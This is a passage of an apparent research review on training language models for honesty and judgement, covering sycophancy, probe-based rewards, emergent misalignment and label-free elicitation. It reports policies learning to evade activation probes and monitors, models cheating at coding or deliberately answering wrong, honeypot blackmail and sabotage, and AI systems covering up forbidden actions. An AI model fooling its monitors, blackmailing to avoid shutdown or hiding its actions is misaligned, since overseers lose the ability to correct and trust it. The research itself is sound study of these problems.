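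Jain and colleagues found that the three forms of sycophancy mostly share attention heads, although their abstract describes the forms as relying on "distinct attention circuitry". Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered more for the warm form than for the others, and none was specific to either of the other two. The three forms also share a dominant direction in the activations, so a single probe might detect part of all three. But removing the directions that identified each form changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so a policy could probably move away from the pattern a probe detects and remain sycophantic. All these results come from one model.

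### Training against sycophancy without labels

Sycophancy is a natural target for new training methods because ordinary preference training can make it worse. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues compare it with verbosity, since in both cases the reward model scores something raters tend to like, agreement or length, as if it were helpfulness. Collecting more preference labels from the same raters would reproduce the error. For factual questions, though, a developer can get labels without this error by adding a false user opinion to a question with a known answer.

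Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to do without even those labels. They adapted the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring rule that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. It rewards an answer for being more common than respondents predicted. Here, the respondents are 64 responses from the same model to the same question. Each response contains a true-or-false answer and a prediction of how many others will answer "true". A response with answer a earns

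$$r=\ln\frac{\bar x_a}{\bar y_a}+\sum_k \bar x_k\ln\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k},$$

where x̄ is the share of the group that gave each answer, ȳ is the group's average prediction (a geometric mean), and y is the response's own prediction. The first term rewards surprisingly common answers. The second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the question is whether Hodgkin was born in Cairo, and the user insists that she wasn't. Of the 64 responses, 48 answer "true" and 16 side with the user. If every response predicted that 60% would answer "true", each "true" scores 0.17 and each "false" −0.52, so training favours the honest answer. But if every response predicted 90%, "true" would be less common than predicted and would score −0.27, while "false" would score 0.82. The method therefore depends on the model learning to predict its own answers. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers score higher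 on average when the group of responses is large and the predictions are well calibrated, but they don't prove that training will make a model honest.

On 100 test questions, the share of SmolLM3-3B's answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method was much less reliable on other models. On the same test, three of the other four models showed no improvement, and the researchers had to choose the fourth's final version by hand, using the correct answers. In five-turn conversations, all five models held their positions for longer, but the gain was statistically clear in only three.

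Two results suggest that the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced answer changes by almost as much as the full method, even though that part of the reward doesn't depend on the model's answer. Mytsyk and colleagues think the instructions may have contributed, because they included a statement that surprisingly common answers would be rewarded. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so it looks free of sycophancy unless the evaluation also measures accuracy.

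Training with labels also took less computation. Fine-tuning on invented user opinions paired with correct answers reduced the rate of changed answers to 1%, using about an eightieth of the computation the Truth Serum needed. The Truth Serum would be more useful where labels are scarce, but Mytsyk and colleagues tested it only on questions with a fixed set of answers. Its reward also depends on the model's own responses, so a false answer that most of the 64 responses share can earn a positive reward.

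### Penalizing an internal sycophancy signal

The Truth Serum uses only the model's outputs. A Stanford student's course project came closer to RLFR by including an internal signal in the reward. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in which the user always favoured a wrong answer. The internal signal was a *persona vector*, the difference between the model's average activations when told to please the user and when told to be accurate.

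The student first rewarded right answers and subtracted a penalty based on an LLM judge's rating of how much the response deferred to the user. In two runs, the judge's rating fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the internal signal rose by about a tenth of its normal variation. The student then added the internal signal to the penalty. The signal fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's rating fell by only 1.7 points, which could be chance, and accuracy barely improved.

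As in RLFR, a frozen copy of the original model computed the internal signal during training. About 73% of the fall in the signal remained when the original model processed the new responses. The policy had mostly learned to write text that scored better on the internal signal without becoming clearly less deferential, and using a frozen copy can't prevent that.

The project used one model, one task and one run with the combined penalty, and it measured deference only with another language model. Its signal was also cruder than RLFR's probes, because the student took a single direction from contrasting instructions instead of fitting a probe to graded examples. The internal penalty could grow much larger than the other parts of the reward, and the student didn't try other weights. The result is therefore a reason to test the fourth premise carefully for sycophancy, but not strong evidence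 that a better probe would fail.

### Honesty about what the model did

A developer can sometimes get exact labels for a model's honesty about its own conduct. If a model edits a test file and reports that it fixed the program, the record of its actions shows that the report is false. But the record doesn't show the model's motives. In OpenAI's work on confessions, models often admitted to giving wrong answers on purpose without admitting why.

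Probes for this kind of honesty seem to work best on the task they were built for. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a 2026 experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat at programming during reinforcement learning. Probes refitted for that task could still distinguish cheating code from honest code, while probes for deception in general did much worse. If this pattern holds elsewhere, developers may be able to reuse the method but not the trained probes, and they will need new labels for each kind of dishonesty.

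A probe's design also affects whether a policy can fool it. Early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used simple probes that averaged activations over the whole response or looked only at the last token. The policy easily evaded these probes as its responses grew longer during training. The researchers switched to an attention probe, which gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the text and was less sensitive to length. RLFR's probes also use attention.

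The best result for honesty came from a different method, the continually updated probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The researchers fitted these probes to examples in which a model had followed an instruction to deceive, and the gain carried over to the separate test of honesty under pressure. This supports the broader idea of training on internal signals, but it doesn't replicate RLFR. The test also concerned beliefs about the world, so it doesn't show whether the model would report its own cheating more honestly.

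### Judgement about research

The argument has the least support for research judgement. The best label for a research direction's promise is whether it succeeds, but that may take years to find out and also depends on luck and funding. Experts can rate directions sooner, but they may share a bias. Developers can try proxies that are easier to check, though they then need evidence that good judgement on the proxy carries over to real research.

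It is also unclear what a probe would detect. A model might represent whether a research direction is likely to succeed, whether experts would approve of it, or whether the proposal is well written. These qualities usually occur together in published work, so the labels wouldn't reliably separate them. A probe fitted to expert ratings could therefore learn to predict approval instead of success, and the same experts would probably not notice.

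## Do the gains from training carry over to tasks that were not trained?

A developer who cannot build a reward for some behaviour might hope that training on other tasks will improve it anyway. This transfer of behaviour is more demanding than rerunning a method such as RLFR with new labels, because the behaviour has to improve without any labels of its own.

### From mathematics to conversation and back

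Developers usually train models for mathematics and for conversation with different prompts and different rewards. If a model trained on mathematics converses badly, either difference could be the cause. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and rewards separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with no training as an assistant, and used the same training algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions on many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model that scored the whole response without a reference.

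In the table, MATH500 and HumanEval measure accuracy in mathematics and programming. The last two columns give the share of conversational comparisons that the model won against a fixed opponent.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
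| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training raised the MATH500 score almost as much as maths training did. Maths training with a verifier also improved conversation, but its gain on AlpacaEval 2 was less than half that of chat training. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 81.0 on MATH500 after chat training and 82.4 after maths training. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 63.6 after chat training and 35.6 after maths training.

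The asymmetry probably comes from what each reward measures. A verifier checks only the final answer, so a muddled solution with the right answer scores as high as a clear one. A reward model scores the whole response, and Yin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from human preferences to recognise sound reasoning as well as good writing. The prompts also have to allow correct responses to differ in these ways. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 with web questions but only 4.4 with maths problems, since correct solutions to the same maths problem differ little in other ways.

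Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same web-question verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Training on verifiable tasks can also undo earlier gains. When Yin and colleagues further trained the chat-trained model on maths with a verifier, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2.

The transfer from chat to mathematics and code may be largely due to the untrained starting point. Every kind of reinforcement learning raised the HumanEval score by about 20 points or more, although the maths and web prompts contained almost no programming. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised it to 83.5. This suggests that training mostly drew out abilities the model already had, so a model that has already been through this stage may gain less from unrelated prompts. Reasoning errors on MATH500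 also fell from 26.6% to about 20% of problems, so the improvement was not limited to the format of answers. Maths training still did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

The conversation scores need some caution because another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, assigned them. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but gave much lower scores on AlpacaEval 2 (21.9 for chat training and 8.9 for maths training), which narrowed the gap from 31 points to 13. On Arena-Hard, the gap remained after a correction for length and formatting. But a reward model and an LLM judge may share biases, and no human readers compared the answers.

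### Seven ways to fail at seeking the truth

Honest advice and sound judgement may not be single skills that training can improve as a whole. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI safety fellowship programme, examined the related question of whether a model can use reasoning to challenge its own beliefs. The researchers had no agreed definition of success, so they listed seven kinds of failure and looked for a way to measure each.

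| Failure | Measurement | Support for the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | An LLM judge that uses a debate | Correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings |
| Avoiding a true answer because it may offend | The same judge | The same |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge | The same |
| Confirmation bias | The martingale test of He and colleagues | More bias goes with worse forecasts and paper reviews |
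| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether the model omits opposing points after a user backs a wrong answer | Questions with a known answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the model's other answers | Strong correlation with rankings on LMArena, where users vote on answers |
| Vagueness that makes a claim impossible to refute | Whether the answer helps another model predict outside information | None: the measure failed |

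The researchers then trained models on one aspect and tested them on others. About half the time, the training didn't help or made the results worse. Very few pairs of trained and tested aspects showed consistent improvement, and in both clear cases the two aspects came from the same subject area. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion about such questions, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent.

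Across system prompts, they also found zero correlation between accuracy in forecasting events and accuracy in predicting the outcome of academic reviews. This is limited evidence about training, because the researchers compared prompts, not trained models. The prompts also made little difference to forecasting. Average Brier scores ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235, so chance variation could have hidden a modest correlation.

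The gains from one training method carried over to other subjects and other measures. Its reward was the share of considerations in a human answer that the model's answer also included. Suppose a person gives five considerations for and against banning cars from a city centre, and the model's answer includes four of them and adds six others. The reward is 0.8, and the six additions don't lower it. Human answers of mixed quality are therefore usable, because the model isn't penalized for including considerations the person missed.

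The researchers report very large improvements, which they attribute to the model's new ability to reason at much greater length. The model became better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at weighing them, which fits a reward that measures recall and ignores precision. Training on forecasts with known outcomes, using the Brier score as the reward, improved judgement on forecasts and also made the model somewhat more willing to give unwelcome answers. Combining the two kinds of training worked poorly, even though the first should help a model find considerations and the second should help it weigh them.

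The researchers describe the study as preliminary and warn against treating it as conclusive. They don't know whether their LLM judge would stay accurate if training optimized against it. LMArena is also a questionable measure of truth-seeking, because users may vote for answers that flatter them. Still, the results give developers good reason to measure sycophancy separately after reducing factual errors, rather than assume it fell too.

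### A way of finishing work

Work habits may carry over to untrained tasks better than judgement does. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that the program passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. A program that passed 9 of 12 requested checks scored 0.75, or zero if it also broke an old feature.

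The share of tasks solved rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six benchmarks. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add new features to existing software, it rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, where a model has hours to build an entire system, the number of tasks solved rose from 1 to 5 out of 20, although training had included nothing on that scale.

Mehta and colleagues compared the records of both models on tasks that only the trained one solved. The original model had usually come close. On DeepSWE, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model checked every requirement before it stopped. When it had to write a decompressor without any files to test it on, it first wrote a compressor to make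 some. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model carried over "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of the subject.

The explanation is plausible, but the three researchers read only the trained model's successes, which were bound to show good habits. All three work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks. The study also covered only programming tasks with automatic checks. However, they cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, without any programming, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

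Some of these habits would help with tasks that have no verifier. A model that rechecks every instruction would be less likely to leave the Nobel Prize out of Dorothy Hodgkin's biography. But the compressor was useful because a model can test whether a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. It can't build a similar test for whether Hodgkin was the most important crystallographer of her century.

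A habit may also disappear when the task gets harder. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gave a model the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, and asked it to find several inputs that produce a given output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 312. Working backwards from the output shows that the first digit must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and the third 2 or 7, which immediately gives all eight solutions. A brute-force search would instead try numbers one by one, starting at 000.

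Reinforcement learning taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to work backwards. On new functions about as difficult as those in training, it worked backwards 85% of the time and was about 90% accurate. On three harder sets of problems, it worked backwards less than half the time and often searched until it ran out of space. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that changed the length of the string, which none of the training functions did.

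The remedy was to add problems with only one solution to the training. These looked less like the test, which asked for several solutions, but they made working backwards more reliable. With the mixed training, the model worked backwards nearly twice as often on the harder sets and was much more accurate. Its accuracy on familiar problems stayed about the same, so testing only on those would have missed the improvement.

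### Teaching a model why

Training for good conduct faces the same risk, and its failures are harder to find because nobody can list every situation in which a model might misbehave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied three *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something seriously wrong. In one, an agent about to be shut down discovers an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail. In another, the agent could sabotage research, and in the third it could frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

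The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. They then generated new examples with instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. In a third dataset, a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
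|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

The AI behaved well in all the training examples of dilemmas like those in the test, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from how it explained its behaviour. Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about such dilemmas. It also did better on a separate automated audit, where it produced the best overall result.

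The last row suggests that switching to advice was not enough by itself. The researchers also had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice data to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the advice without that step barely reduced misbehaviour. What a model learns from an example seems to depend heavily on details of the answer that a simple label, such as "didn't blackmail anyone", leaves out.

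Other training that did not resemble the test also helped. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the model had no use for the tools.

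By contrast, training directly on the test situations can leave most of a model's misalignment in place while making it harder to detect, as Kutasov and colleagues point out. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

Their own success has a similar weakness, because the honeypots are contrived and a model might learn to recognise contrived moral dilemmas in general. The researchers used models trained before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the models could not have remembered these particular stories, but they could still have suspected they were being tested. The broader audit makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model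 from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

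The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted those whose gains carried over surprisingly well, while Lindsey describes what often happens. A developer should therefore expect a typical dataset to do worse than the best ones in *Teaching Claude Why*, and will need tests unlike the training data to tell whether the gains from its own dataset carry over.

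### Do good habits spread as easily as bad ones?

Training on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour well beyond that task, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code or on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. The model then behaved badly on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on matching sets of secure code and good advice did not have this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this problem, notes that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, including methods that adjust only a tiny part of the model.

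These findings don't allow a fair comparison of how easily bad and good behaviour spread, because GPT-4o already behaved well most of the time and had little room to improve. If a model behaves badly in 2% of cases, for example, training on bad examples could raise that rate by up to 98 percentage points, while training on good ones could lower it by only 2. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of honeypot cases at the start, and training it on good advice about one kind of problem did improve its behaviour on another.

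Training on good examples can also reverse the damage quickly. After GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the broader misalignment completely. This may be easier than teaching a new good behavior, because the model only had to return to its earlier behavior.

Bad habits still seem to take less careful preparation to teach than good ones. Training on many different sets of bad advice led to bad behavior well beyond the subject of the advice, whereas thousands of good examples in *Teaching Claude Why* had little effect until the researchers improved the explanations. The two experiments used different models and tests, so this comparison is not conclusive. A fair test would start with a model that behaves badly about half the time and give it equal amounts of good and bad examples on the same subject. Like *Not All Misalignment Is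 Alike*, it should measure the change from the original model, use a matched control, and separate misconduct from a loss of ability.

Researchers still disagree about why the bad habits spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the spread is broad but uneven. They could use a model's activations on particular questions before narrow training to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterward. Training also shifted the activations on the training prompts and the test questions in partly similar ways. A habit may therefore spread to questions that the model already represents similarly to the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules to teach the narrow task without the broader damage, but found none that clearly worked.

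Bad advice about cars consists largely of false statements, so training a model to state falsehoods can also worsen other kinds of conduct. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods might likewise make it more honest in general. Prasad and colleagues did not test Gemma for sycophancy before and after RLFR, which could have provided evidence of such an effect.

### A delay or a ceiling?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects transfer to improve as training becomes broader. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued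 the pattern, in effect performing a rough regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from maths competitions to programming to many other tasks, and says skills already carry over substantially from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't.

In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel asks Dario Amodei why companies pay to train models on particular office programs if models generalize so well. Amodei replies that the training is meant to provide enough variety for general skill to emerge, not to cover every program. But he has some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He thinks that if AI falls short, it will be because models master all verifiable tasks but only some of the others. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary, mostly agrees with him about generalization,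 but adds that models do less well on tasks they weren't trained on.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that even "squishier" abilities, such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, have followed the same curve as other abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees, and thinks performance on tasks that can't be checked follows a lower curve.

A lower curve could mean that models need more training on checkable tasks to match direct training, or that no amount would be enough. The alignment researcher Jacob Pfau has guessed that matching direct training by transfer would usually take 3 to 10 times as many examples if the two tasks are close, as when a model trains on olympiad problems and then has to judge which of two proofs is clearer. If the amount of training that developers can afford grew fourfold every year, needing that many more examples would delay progress by about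 10 to 20 months.

Even a delay could take a lot of computation to overcome. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's benchmark results, that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the benefit of using 100 times more computation when a model answers. If ordinary gains require that much, a developer may not have enough computation to make up for weak transfer with several times more training.

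The results of Yin and colleagues hint at both a delay and a ceiling. Training the small Qwen model on 5,000 web questions with a verifier brought it to 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as training it on 1,000 chat prompts with a reward model (34.8). The web questions therefore took five times as many examples to reach a similar score, which is within Pfau's range. But General-Reasoner-4B used 230,000 web questions and did no better, which looks like a ceiling. Amodei could fairly answer that this is one small model, and that questions with short, checkable answers are still a narrow kind of training data, whatever their subjects.

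Anthropic's evidence for a single curve is also limited. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but another Claude model judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic calls a task open-ended when the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like. Its example is a fault that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, where Claude found the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The result was easy to check, even though the task was hard to specify. Anthropic also reports that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue.

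Expert grades collected over several generations of models would be better evidence. Epoch AI's two rounds of grading, in October and November 2026, are a start, but two rounds are too few to show a trend, and they may have used different tasks.

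## Do methods that need few or no labels survive harder tests?

A developer who has no trustworthy labels for a task can also try to use fewer labels, or none. *Easy-to-hard generalization* trains a model with labels on easy cases and relies on that training to carry over to hard ones. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no external labels and tries to draw out knowledge already in the model. Feature rewards belong to neither group, because Prasad and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of labels to fit their probes.

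Developers want to use these methods on questions that people can't answer reliably, but researchers test them on tasks with known answers. The researchers hide those answers from the method and use them only to score the result.

### Hiding the answers

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an early version of this test, called *sandwiching*. The model must know more about a subject than ordinary people but less than experts. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound advice from a model that has read a lot of both medical research and misinformation. They are not allowed to consult doctors or textbooks, and doctors judge the advice only at the end.

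In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions. Participants could question an unreliable chatbot however they liked. On exam questions from MMLU, they got 75% right with the chatbot's help and 57% without it, while the chatbot's best score alone was 66%. On questions about stories they had too little time to read, they got 77% with help and 49% without it, while the chatbot's best score alone was 67%.

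This was easier than the real problem, because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. The answer key also revealed overconfidence that the participants couldn't have noticed themselves. When the researchers pooled their votes, the group was 99% sure of its answer to 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* replaces the people with a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers, to find its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is then

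$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes don't lower its score.

Large models trained on labels from a smaller model almost always outperform it. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest model trained on the smallest model's labels recovered about 25% of the gap between the smallest model's performance and what the largest achieves with correct labels. An extra training term that encouraged the large model to favor its own answers, even against the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But large models usually recovered only about 10% on the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which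 is the task in the study closest to judging open-ended work.

A large model can outperform its supervisor because it already has some grasp of the task, and learning to apply that is easier than learning the supervisor's scattered mistakes. With unlimited data, though, it would learn to copy the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues saw the large model start to do this during training when the gap between the models was large. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data, but finding that moment requires the hidden answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from theory that the strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels, and that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated.

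The copying problem may get worse when the supervisors are people. A future model will probably be very good at modeling human beliefs and errors, so it could learn to predict what a person would say more easily than GPT-4 could learn a small model's quirks. The test may also be too easy because these models' training text contained many examples of people doing the same tasks competently, whereas it may contain no examples of superhuman work.

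### Looking for truth without labels

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced, fits a probe without any labels. Take the question "Was Dorothy Hodgkin born in Cairo?" The model reads it twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". A probe turns the activations from each reading into a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Nobody tells the probe which answer is right, but exactly one of them must be. The method therefore looks for a probe that minimises the average of

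$$\big[\,p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\,\big]^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2$$

over many questions. The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other is the confidence term, which is small only if the probe firmly rejects one of the answers.

| Probability for "yes" | Probability for "no" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
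| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Both terms are needed, because one alone would allow a useless probe that always answers 0.5, and the other alone would allow a useless probe that rejects everything. But the top and bottom rows have the same total, so the method can sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. The researchers reported the accuracy for whichever choice of true group scored higher, which uses a little information from the labels.

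Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using the labelled probe. It also resisted misleading prompts. When a prompt full of wrong answers lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS still scored 83.8%.

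*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) works with the model's predictions instead of its activations, and labels a whole dataset together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels by

$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-I,$$

where I counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. Suppose the dataset contains four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Labelling them false, true, false and true scores well. It contains no contradictions, and a model that has seen honesty labelled as more harmless readily predicts the same of correct code. The algorithm starts from a few random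 labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It repairs any contradictions and keeps changes that raise the score, along with a few that don't.

Llama 3.1 8B classified proposed solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K as right or wrong. Its accuracy was 77.0% after training on ICM's labels and 78.1% after training on correct ones, while CCS reached 67.0%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

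ICM can't find a concept that doesn't stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Anthropic also says the method doesn't work with long inputs, because many labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. That would be a problem for grading biographies or research plans.

### How high was the bar?

*Bootstrapped few-shot prompting* takes much less compute. A *few-shot prompt* shows the model some examples with answers before it asks a new question. In the bootstrapped version, the model first labels some examples without help. Eight of these, four labelled "true" and four "false", go into a prompt for labelling more examples, and the new labels are then used in a longer prompt.

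In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues combined this with a check for contradictions. On the datasets from the ICM paper, the combined method closed between 83% and 100% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Much of the benefit must therefore come from showing the model what kind of task it faces, and a method can nearly match correctly labelled examples on these datasets without being good at finding truth.

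The ceiling was also low because the training sets were small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased them from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. A larger set of correct labels can teach a model something new, which elicitation by definition doesn't do.

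They also found that correct labels had leaked into one of ICM's results. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ICM reached 90.9%, close to the 92.0% for correct labels. But its check for contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that isn't home to its country's government. The check forced all four to have the same label, so a model that recognised one as wrong would label the other three correctly too.

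They also could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On one dataset, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A developer could use an answer key to stop at the peak, but ICM is meant for developers who don't have one.

### When something else stands out more than truth

The datasets in these experiments have three convenient properties. Truth is the most conspicuous difference between the examples, about half of the examples are true, and every example has a right answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They tested CCS, several other probes and bootstrapped prompting on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models had to judge statements without reasoning first. The easy-to-hard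 method was a probe fitted to labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

In the GSM8K version, the 8-billion-parameter model received a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem and had to identify the correct one. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt attributing one of the two answers, picked at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution, for example by adding exclamation marks, changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2. An authority's opinion probably influences the model more than exclamation marks do, and real requests contain this kind of distraction.

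The next dataset, LIAR, consists of public statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Political leaning served as the distraction, so the researchers didn't have to add one. They made sure it was uncorrelated with accuracy, so a method couldn't use it to identify true statements. When they asked in the prompt whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. Nearly every method's answers still did so when the researchers asked whether the statement was factually correct.

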